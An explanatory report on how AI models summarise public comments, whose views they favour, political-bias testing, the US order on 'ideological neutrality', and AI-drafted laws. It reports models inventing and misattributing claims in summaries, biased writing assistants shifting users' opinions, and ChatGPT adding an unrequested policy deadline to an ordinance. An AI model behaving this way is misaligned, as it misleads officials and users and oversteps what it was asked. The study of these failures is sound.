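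The evidence supports using these tools to organise letters that someone will read, but is much weaker for using them to screen out letters unread, especially in the United States, where overlooking one argument can invalidate a rule. Ascher suggests that agencies run a model on past dockets and compare its summaries with their own analysis, or check its summary of a new docket against comments that staff have independently judged significant.

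Staff could also read every response that Consult marks as giving no reason, since the Scottish officials found some of the missing points in those responses. Consult used that label 1,086 times in the Scottish consultation. At the reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds per response, reading them all would take about seven hours.

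## Do AI summaries represent what people said?

Language models can reliably identify whether a comment supports or opposes a rule. They are much less consistent at identifying what the commenter argued, and in one large study their summaries reflected unusual opinions less well than common ones. Nobody has properly tested whether officials given the same comments and deadline would do better.

### Five errors in one summary

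Suppose the agriculture department receives only ten comments on its plan for monthly well tests.

| Comment | From | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dairy farmer | Opposes. Twelve tests would cost her $1,800 a year, which she can't afford. |
| 2, 3 | Two dairy farmers | Oppose. The tests are too expensive. |
| 4 | Dairy farmer | Opposes. The county's only laboratory can't handle that many samples. |
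| 5 | Dairy farmer in the north | Opposes. Her wellheads are under ice from December to February. |
| 6 | Dairy association | Opposes. Four tests a year would be enough. |
| 7, 8, 9 | Three residents | Support. Contaminated wells have made people ill. |
| 10 | Resident | Supports, without giving a reason. |

A model might summarise them like this:

> Nearly all commenters opposed monthly testing. Farmers objected to the price of laboratory tests, and some said they would have to close. The dairy association, which asked for four tests a year, put the cost at $1,800. Supporters described illnesses from contaminated wells.

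The model made up the claim about closing, which nobody mentioned. It attributed the $1,800 figure to the association, but the figure came from a farmer. It dropped a rare argument, the one about ice. It also merged two distinct arguments by treating the laboratory's lack of capacity as a complaint about price, although a subsidy would address only the price. "Nearly all" overstates the opposition, since only six of the ten opposed the rule.

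An official who looks up the association's letter will see that it contains no cost estimate, but nothing in the summary would lead them to look up comment 5. Software that only sorts letters, without writing any text, can still drop, merge and miscount arguments.

### Quotations as a safeguard

One defence against invented and misattributed claims is to make the model quote its source. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 4,322 submissions to the European Commission about its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on matters such as manipulative web design and subscription traps. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, listed the topics in each passage and copied out at least one supporting quotation for each topic. When software compared the 20,951 quotations with the original passages, 99.1% matched exactly or closely. About 190 did not, and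 the model may have made some of those up.

A genuine quotation can still be placed under the wrong topic, and the team left a systematic check of the topics to future work. Quotations also don't show what was left out. Before the model read any PDF attachment, a filter removed paragraphs that looked like scanning errors. The filter worked badly on tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements, so a farmer's table of test results could be removed before the model had a chance to summarise it. The software records every paragraph it skipped, so an analyst can check them.

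The model could also add topics to the seven the researchers supplied. These additions made up 11.4% of all the topics it recorded and included age verification and digital ownership, which a fixed list would have missed. But the model created 1,458 new labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Software and a manual review cut them to 224. Each merger risks losing a real distinction, so the project's public website shows the labels before and after merging.

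### Four models on one docket

Najera and colleagues tested how much the choice of model changes which arguments officials see. They used 1,260 comments on a 2016 proposal about which foods a shop must stock to accept payments from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers.

In the first part of the study, four models read each comment and recorded its stance and its main argument, in one or two words of their own choosing. Each model did this five times with differently worded instructions. One version was as short as possible, and another told the model it was a senior policy analyst. The researchers measured accuracy against 150 comments they had labelled themselves.

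In the second part, the models had to choose the main argument from a rubric of 17 categories. Nutrition researchers had developed the rubric for a 2018 study after reading 303 of the same comments. Each model repeated this task ten times.

| Model | Stance correct (own labels) | Average number of themes (own labels) | Theme correct (rubric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 70% |
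| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 41% |

All four models scored about equally well on stance, but they produced very different numbers of themes. Mistral Medium had the best stance score and the worst theme score, so an agency that chose its model by testing stance alone would have picked the one that got most of the themes wrong. Developers have since released stronger models, but the warning about testing only stance still applies.

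The theme scores may be somewhat harsh. The rubric has separate categories for "nutrition", "health" and the relationship between the two, so some of the wrong answers were probably close to correct.

The models' own labels hardly overlapped. Najera and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap that MinHash estimates. Labels from two different models had an average similarity of 0.03, while labels from the same model with two sets of instructions averaged 0.13, so changing the model made more difference than rewording the instructions.

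However, the software compared exact words, so "food access" and "access to food" would count as unrelated. The low score for a single model suggests that much of the difference was in phrasing. When the researchers later grouped similar labels by meaning, the models still chose different themes, but that part of the study covered only 40 comments.

### What the rubric hid

To see where the four models disagreed, Najera and colleagues compared the theme that each model had assigned most often to a comment.

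| Result for a comment | Own labels | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

When models assign three or four different themes to the same comment, the researchers call this a "deep" disagreement and take it as a sign that the comment makes several arguments at once. The rubric removed most of these disagreements, but Najera and colleagues argue that it suppressed rather than resolved them, because the instructions told each model to choose the single category closest to the comment's main point. If a shopkeeper writes that fresh food will spoil and that the shop has no room for it, two models can both choose "perishability" and leave out the point about space.

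The range of themes also narrowed when the models used the rubric. The researchers measured this range with entropy, which is higher when comments spread evenly over many themes. The spread was equivalent to 36 to 64 equally common themes when the models used their own labels, compared with about five when they used the rubric.

But the rubric also removed disagreements that were never real. One comment that the researchers give as an example of deep disagreement received labels including "reduced access", "access concerns" and "food access", which could all describe the same point. The experiment can't separate differences of interpretation from differences of wording, so the 78.3% is best read as an upper limit. Stronger evidence is that the models still chose different themes for 61% of comments when they all had to use the same 17 categories.

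Even that figure depends heavily on nine form letters, because near-copies of them make up 475 of the 1,260 comments and the percentages count every copy. Each letter accounts for about 4% of the docket on average, so disagreement over one could move the results by several points. The comments also came from a single docket on a fairly technical subject, and the models might behave differently on a more polarised one.

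### Forty comments and a human reader

For the last part of the study, the researchers removed the duplicate letters and chose ten comments from each row of the table above. The four models and one human annotator labelled all 40 independently. The researchers then showed each of them other labels for the same comments and let them revise their own.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, always to an idea that another model had already produced. Mistral and Llama each changed 17. The annotator changed 21, nine of them to an idea that no model had produced in the first round.

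A convenience-store worker wrote that a requirement to display a set number of units would leave perishable food to spoil. Gemini labelled this comment "inventory waste", while Llama and Mistral labelled it "small business impact". An official who saw only the broader label would not learn about the spoilage, a specific problem the agency could fix.

This part of the study supports only modest conclusions. The annotator saw up to eight labels for each comment, with supporting quotations, whereas each model saw four labels without quotations, so the revision rates are not comparable. The annotator had also been told not to look anything up about the rule, and another reader might have produced different ideas. The count of new ideas also depends on which labels the researchers treated as equivalent. Half of Llama's second-round labels counted as new before the researchers merged similar labels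 by hand, and 30% did afterwards.

Najera and colleagues combine these steps into what they call an Interpretive Audit Pipeline. An agency would run several models on its docket, keep each model's labels, and have people read the comments on which the models disagree. This is more informative than trusting one model, but it may not save much reading. With the rubric, the models disagreed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments. Limiting the review to deep disagreements and disputes over stance would cut that to a manageable 266. Staff would still need to read some of the comments on which the models agreed, because four models can all overlook the same sentence.

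### Minority opinions

Whereas Najera and colleagues examined labels, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined whether people who had written an opinion would find it in the finished summary. Its researchers asked the US public ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance, and collected 300 written opinions on each. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

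Another 4,500 people each wrote their view on one of the questions, read a summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected that view. They also rated how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers the summary was. The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model to predict the scores from a question, an opinion and a summary. The model could then compare a summary with every opinion that had gone into it, which would have been too slow and expensive for people to do.

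The judge scored 18 models, from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Their averages across all four measures ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. In a separate check of two models, opinions near the end of a long list did no worse than those at the start.

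To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one on whether tariffs would help or harm the country and one on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways:

- **By the writer's own judgment.** Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and those who answered yes counted as the minority.
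- **By the text.** Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared how crowded the space around it was with the space around its 20 nearest neighbours. If the neighbours' surroundings were on average one and a half times as crowded, the answer scored 1.5. On the tariff question, the tenth of answers with the highest scores in each camp counted as the minority.

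The two methods identified mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many of the people who felt they were in the minority had written something ordinary, often while saying they were unsure. People who wrote unusual texts usually did not think they were in the minority.

People who considered themselves a minority and people who wrote unusual texts both received lower representativeness scores. For the self-described minority, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For unusual texts, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The judge's scale compresses eight rating points into the range from 0 to 1, so these gaps equal between a sixth and two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale. The gap for a randomly chosen group of the same size was only 0.001 or 0.002, so chance does not explain the result.

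The automatic judge might explain part of the gap. Its representativeness scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings, which is useful for averages but far from exact. If the judge tends to give unusual opinions low scores even when a summary includes them, that would produce a gap by itself, and the random groups would not reveal this. The researchers could have settled the question by asking the 2,000 participants to rate the summaries.

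The results across models strengthen this doubt. In a further test of all ten questions, the gap for unusual texts was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, however capable. Either better models had not learned to represent unusual opinions, or the judge was creating much of the gap. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results do not show that they have solved the problem.

A lower score also does not always mean a summary is flawed. One of the unusual answers came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary for policymakers can reasonably leave that out. The software would rate the letter about frozen wells as just as unusual, but that letter could change the rule. A summariser therefore has to judge whether a rare point matters, and the study did not test that.

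### Ways to keep rare views

Some researchers have tried to protect minority views by having the model estimate how common each opinion is before writing the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this can improve coverage in larger models but works less consistently in smaller ones, which may get the estimates wrong. An agency could instead have staff check the opinion labels and then count them with ordinary software.

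Another approach shows officials a small set of real comments instead of a summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies methods that choose the set so that each comment represents about the same number of participants. Using real comments prevents invention and misattribution, because every word comes from a commenter. But these methods would still leave out the northern farmer's letter about ice. If software chose seven comments to represent 4,000, each would stand for about 570 people, and the farmer is only one. An agency would need a separate search for rare facts, like the one the UK transport department built into its tool.

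### When disagreement disappears

Merging different views into one theme can make a dispute look like agreement. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that a model grouped its material into fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. The comparison used only one analyst, so some of the difference may be personal style. Spangher and colleagues worry that AI summaries would reduce a large docket to procedural points, because 60% of the claims in model-written comments were procedural, compared with 16% of people's claims. But they tested models on writing comments, which is a different task from summarising them.

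A Canadian case shows how hard it is to trace the cause. In 2025 the government asked the public 26 questions about its AI strategy and received 64,600 responses. It also commissioned 32 papers from a panel of 28 experts. Officials used four AI models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find common themes in the responses, and also used AI on the experts' papers.

In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared the resulting government report with those papers. According to Geist, the experts agreed that people must be able to trust AI but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The report presented trust as a settled goal and largely left out the dispute.

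That comparison does not prove that the models were at fault. Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the papers, so he was partly comparing AI summaries with each other. Officials may also have softened the language themselves, as governments did before they had AI. Anyone can investigate further, because the government published the experts' papers. It had not published the survey responses, so outsiders could not check those summaries in the same way.

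### Would people do better?

Human analysts also miss things, and they disagree with each other, as the UK government found with two groups of experts on the water review. The Department for Transport concluded from its own tests that "ground truth is slippery". Where two people had labelled the same responses, its tool's labels generally matched theirs at least as closely as the two people's labels matched each other.

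This is a fair objection to any study that treats one person's labels as the truth, including the theme scores in Najera's study. But agreement is a poor measure of whether a summary keeps people's arguments, because two analysts who both overlook the ice agree perfectly. A tool can also match people closely on common themes, which make up most of the labels, and still miss the rare ones.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with five people on 903 answers from a survey of European doctoral students, but it does not really provide a human baseline. For every pair of answers, the study checked whether the person and the model made the same choice to group the two together or keep them apart. On a scale corrected for chance, where 0 is random agreement and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.61 for detailed codes and 0.54 for broader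 themes.

The study describes these figures as close to the human score of 0.68. That score measures how closely each person's themes matched their own codes, not how well two people agree, because only one person coded each question. Agreement on codes also varied widely by question, from 0.35 to 0.85. The coders said afterwards that the model's work reflected their own and that they would support using it. This is encouraging, but they had just seen the model's answers.

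The closest thing to a fair comparison is an early 2024 trial in which Australia's financial regulator had people and Meta's Llama 2 summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Assessors who did not know which summaries were which gave the human ones 81% and the AI ones 47%, according to interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*. ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reported that the AI scored lower on every criterion.

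The assessors complained about several of the failures in the well-testing example. They found analysis that was not in the submission, recommendations taken from an attachment instead of the submission, and central points that the AI had missed. One summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement. Llama 2 was far weaker than current models, so the scores are out of date. The assessors judged human and AI work without knowing which was which, which was good design. But they judged only summaries of single submissions, so the results can't show whether a summary of thousands of submissions would include one person's argument.

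A test to settle the question would start with a closed docket of several thousand comments. Lawyers and subject experts would read all of them without time pressure and list every distinct argument, with the number of people who made it. Separate teams would then summarise the docket under the same deadline, some using only officials, some only a model, and some both together. Assessors who did not know how each summary was produced would check it against the list and count all five kinds of error. These readers would miss some arguments too, so any genuine argument found only in a summary should go on the list.

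Such a test would need about 200 rare arguments to distinguish reliably between a method that keeps 80% of them and one that keeps 90%, or somewhat fewer if both methods tend to miss the same ones. Finding that many would probably take several dockets. An expert who spent two minutes on each letter would need about 133 hours to read a docket of 4,000. The result for officials working with a model would be the most useful, since most agencies that have described their tools say that staff still review the output.

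## Whose views do language models favour?

In the largest study of this question, comments that language models wrote on proposed federal rules agreed more often with government and industry than with labour unions. The gap was small for the most capable model, and human commenters also seem to side with unions less often. Results from tests of general political slant vary by country, issue and method. Whether any of these results counts as bias depends on the definition of "neutral".

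### Three meanings of neutrality

A system can be neutral by treating similar arguments the same way, whoever makes them. It can also be neutral by reporting views in proportion to how many people hold them, or by keeping any opinion of its own out of the text. These standards often lead to the same result, but they conflict when many people make a claim with little evidence behind it.

Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 letters about the well tests claim that opening a well every month lets bacteria in, but none offers evidence. In another letter, a county health officer encloses ten years of records from wells that were opened monthly and stayed clean. A proportional summary would spend three quarters of its length on the bacteria claim and perhaps a line on the records. A summary that applied the same standard to every argument would weigh each claim by its evidence and put the records first.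 A summary that expressed no opinion might list both claims without comparing the evidence, because the comparison favours one side.

Equal treatment suits an agency best, and proportion often suits a legislator. Keeping the model's opinion out makes sense for questions of value, such as how much cost is acceptable for cleaner water, but on a question of fact it can hide what the official most needs to know. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that political neutrality can have incompatible meanings, and that removing all political judgment from a model is not feasible and may not be desirable.

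### How DOCKETBench works

Spangher and colleagues built DOCKETBench from their collection of federal comments to compare what models write about a proposed rule with what people wrote. It covers 558 dockets and 43,371 distinct claims by human commenters. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and two versions of Meta's Llama.

The prompt asked the model which comments the public was likely to submit, although the paper describes the task as asking how a proposed rule should change. It told the model to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts, but did not mention unions. The results therefore show how well models predict public comments, and only indirectly what the models would recommend.

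For each claim a model wrote, software found up to three of the most similar human claims in the same docket. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each pair as the same point, a related point, a different point or an opposing one. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match a human claim, and recall is the share of human claims that match one of the model's.

In the ten-comment docket on well tests, people made five distinct claims. If a model predicted four claims, one about cost and three that nobody had made, such as a request for a longer phase-in, its precision would be 25% and its recall 20%.

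In the real test, precision ranged from 18% for GPT-5 to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, and recall from 27% to 40%. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on a topic that people had raised but made a point that no person had made. The models' comments were also spread more evenly across a docket, covering 78% to 99% of its provisions, while people's comments covered 46%.

The models matched human commenters much better on writing style. When the models wrote full comments, 65% to 80% of their stylistic features, such as citing market trends, also appeared in human comments on the same docket. Spangher and colleagues conclude that models can sound like commenters without raising the same concerns.

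That is probably right, but the two sets of figures exaggerate the contrast. The researchers compared each stylistic feature with every group of human features in the docket, but each claim with at most three human claims. A stylistic feature such as "cites market trends" is also far easier to match than a specific objection to one provision. The main results don't include a human commenter's precision for comparison, so it is hard to judge how low 18% is. A comment with a low score can still be useful, since a valid point that nobody else raised counts as a miss.

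The difference in how often people and models objected is harder to dismiss. Only 5% of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed the agency's proposal, compared with 30% of people's. Requests for modifications appeared in 86% of its claims and 44% of people's. The prompt's instruction to make "a concrete point about a specific provision" may have contributed, since it leaves little room for a demand to withdraw the whole rule. Still, an agency that used such a model to forecast public reaction could underestimate outright opposition.

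### Whose side the models took

Spangher and colleagues measured agreement using only the pairs in which the model and the person made the same point or opposing ones. The agreement rate is the share of those pairs in which they made the same point. A rate of 0.38 for unions means that the model agreed with the union in 38% of those pairs and disagreed in 62%.

| Who wrote the claims | Agreement with government | With industry | With labour unions | With all commenters |
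|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Human commenters | too few pairs | 0.77 | too few pairs | 0.75 |

Four of the five models agreed least with unions, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed least with expert organisations. For GPT-5, the gap between industry and unions was only seven points, and the 95% confidence interval for unions, 0.53 to 0.71, includes the industry figure.

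About half of the overall gap comes from what unions write about. Three quarters of their claims concern safety, and the models sided with safety claims less often than with procedural or economic ones, whoever made them. The models also argued both for and against 33% of union claims, compared with 17% of other groups' claims.

The models did not overlook unions more than other groups, however. Once the researchers allowed for the mix of commenters in each docket, every group's share of the matched claims was within a few percent of what chance would produce. The paper's conclusion that models rarely make the points of unions, advocates or individuals is therefore misleading, because the models missed most of what every group said. When the models did address a group's point, the position they took differed by group.

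### Why personas did not help

The researchers also told each model to write as seven kinds of commenter in turn, including a union, a company and an ordinary citizen. Precision changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Recall rose by 12 to 27 points, mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims.

Asking a model to write as a particular group, such as a union, barely helped it make the points that group had actually made. Across the seven roles, a model's claims matched those of its assigned group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 1.03 to 1.07 times for other groups. The role did change which side a model took, sometimes in odd ways. For example, GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency but 51% when it wrote as an individual.

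Spangher and colleagues think the models lacked information. A prompt that describes a union's usual concerns can lead a model to write about worker safety, but it can't supply details such as someone slipping on an iced-over well cover last winter. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its precision from 18% to 25%, which supports this explanation, but doing the same for GPT-5-mini added less than two percentage points. They also suggest that the legal language of a proposed rule leads models to write more like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this.

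The description of each role was one short paragraph, so a fuller one might work better. Someone using a chatbot to write a comment needs to give it facts, because telling it to write like a farmer will not supply them.

### How firm is the result?

The agreement rates depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing those labels agreed with 87% of them. But four other models that checked a larger sample confirmed only 18% to 33% of the "opposing" labels and changed most of the rest to "related". If a quarter of the "opposing" labels and all the "same" labels were correct, GPT-4o-mini's overall agreement would rise from 0.57 to about 0.84.

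The researchers then had two more models relabel all 1.13 million pairs. Unions still came last, by 7 to 51 points, but the ranking of the five models changed. So the finding that models side with unions least is more reliable than the estimated size of the gap or GPT-5's apparent lead. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

The human figure of 0.75 is also an imperfect benchmark. People who comment on the same rule often share a position, which raises their agreement. A model that argued both sides of every question equally would score about 0.5, though many people would call it neutral.

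The paper also contradicts itself about unions. In its table, people agree least with advocacy groups (0.71), but in its text they agree least with unions. The table omits groups with fewer than ten pairs, and unions had only six, four of which agreed. A separate test with 112 union pairs compared claims with comments on other rules from the same agency. In that test, people agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23% to 36% of the time.

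The main text then says that models side against unions even more than people do, but the appendix says they do not. The appendix is more convincing. It concludes that models side with the typical commenter, who does not make the unions' safety demands. Siding with the typical commenter might be acceptable for reporting views in proportion, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a union's safety argument is right.

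### Can a writing assistant change its user's mind?

A farmer who asks a chatbot for help has already picked a side, but the tool could still change what she thinks or what she ends up sending. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in these people's posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

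*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reported two larger experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant completed their sentences as they wrote about questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News, people who used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its position afterward, on a five-point scale, than people who had not used it. The shift also appeared among those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

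The assistant shifted opinions more than the same suggestions did when shown as ordinary text, which suggests that the act of writing is part of the cause. Warnings before or after the task did not help. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on the study, told Scientific American.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon after people finished writing. The experiments show that a biased tool can influence its users, but they can't show that ordinary chatbots do so to the same extent, or that the effect lasts.

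*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence might work. Its participants accepted the assistant's ideas only when they agreed with them, but they couldn't judge ideas it never offered. Similarly, a farmer whose chatbot suggests three arguments about cost may agree with all three and never mention the ice.

Using AI can also change how writers come across. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which had been written with AI. The writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more socially privileged when they used AI. Many writers objected to these distortions when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI version. If the same happens with public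 comments, officials may overestimate how strongly people feel and conclude that most of the comments came from the well-off.

This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with DOCKETBench, where a model hardly ever opposed a proposal. The model chose the position in DOCKETBench, while the AI in this experiment helped writers express their own opinions.

Chatbots may also push people further towards their own side. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, but hostility fell. The average shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended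 to echo the post they answered.

The researchers inferred AI use from signs such as length and perplexity because they could not observe it directly. These signs work better for averages than for single comments. The researchers measured ideology by comparing users' wording with speeches in Congress. If AI makes people write more like politicians, some of the apparent shift in ideology could be a change in vocabulary.

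### Measuring political slant

Developers have published their own tests of political slant. Anthropic's test gives a model two prompts on the same topic, from opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model has to argue in one answer that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and in the other that the law weakens it. A model loses points if one answer is fuller or more engaged than the other. The test also measures whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

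Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Claude graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt asked.

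OpenAI's test comes closer to the third meaning of neutrality, the absence of the model's own opinion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". The company scored answers to 500 prompts against its own rulebook for model behaviour, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. It found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that emotionally charged prompts still produced moderate bias, usually as personal opinions, lopsided coverage or language that inflamed the user's feelings.

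GPT-5 was the least biased model OpenAI had made by OpenAI's measure, but fourth of the five by Anthropic's. Both results can be true because the companies tested different things. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

In an independent study, Bruinsma and colleagues gave six models Swedish writing tasks in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of text, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs, and collected about 148,000 responses. Another model rated each response on a scale from full support for the proposal to full opposition.

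When a prompt did not call the proposal good or bad, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided support for 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, but the wording of the prompts may explain that. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive answer.

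Comparing models that received the same prompts avoids this problem. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about zero. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.5 and the others averaged +0.8. Grok also leaned further to the right than the others on several questions about crime.

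All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The method also favours moderate parties, because it gave every party a position for or against each proposal, with no middle score. A perfectly balanced model would therefore appear closest to whichever party held the mildest positions. Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet finished having people check the ratings. They report that *IssueBench*, the US study that supplied their templates, found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

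The models wrote against a proposal 97% to 99% of the time when asked to treat it as a bad idea, and in favour 83% to 93% of the time when asked to treat it as a good one. A model's default slant therefore matters less to someone who states a position when drafting a public comment than to an official who asks for an overview.

### The US order on ideological bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

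The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance, whatever the model's intended use, so a tool bought to sort public comments is covered. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the guidance.

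Under OMB's guidance, an agency must at least ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, instructions for users and a way to send feedback. The agency may also request other items if it thinks it needs them, including results of bias tests such as paired political prompts. The guidance does not prescribe a test or a passing score. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated these requirements when it reported that vendors must measure and disclose political bias.

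The order also lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it is meant to keep out, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes. Supporters of such programmes see this as making one side's view the neutral standard. In the order's defence, a government may decide what it buys, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A later president could use the same power to list different ideas as biases.

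Rulemaking adds a conflict of interest, because the executive branch writes most proposed rules and also defines neutrality for the software used to process the objections. If a civil rights rule drew thousands of comments about equity, a faithful summary would have to report them prominently. The order doesn't forbid that, but a vendor worried about losing its contract might tune the model to play down such language.

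The neutrality principle also would not stop an agency from telling a model to rebut every critical comment, because the principle permits partisan judgments that the user has asked for. A model could pass every paired-prompt test and still give a trade association's letter more space than a farmer's in a comment summary, because those tests score the arguments a model writes on request and do not measure how it handles arguments that other people wrote.

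## Are bills and regulations already being drafted by AI?

Yes, AI is already drafting bills and regulations, though mostly as first drafts that people then rework. A Brazilian city has passed an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote, and the US Department of Transportation has reportedly used AI to draft an aviation rule. AI-written bills also now reach the lawyers who prepare legislation for the US House of Representatives. But no bill that either chamber of Congress has voted on is known to have been written entirely by AI, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which summarises a Politico investigation.

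### The first bills and ordinances

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold filed a bill to regulate systems like it. The bill's title said it had been drafted with ChatGPT's help. Finegold's staff prompted the chatbot for particular provisions and edited its output. The bill never became law. That same year, California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution whose text came from ChatGPT. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI. The resolution expressed support for Congress paying attention to AI and would not have changed any law.

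In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word request for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents when their water meters were stolen. ChatGPT returned a full draft within seconds. By his own account, Rosário submitted it unchanged and did not tell his 35 colleagues where it came from. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it took effect that November. The council's president called this a dangerous precedent, then conceded that it was likely to become a trend.

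Rosário also said the draft contained ideas he had not asked for, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter. Setting such a deadline is a policy decision because it commits staff and money. The councillors could see it in the text and could have voted it down, but they had no reason to suspect that nobody had checked whether the water department could meet it.

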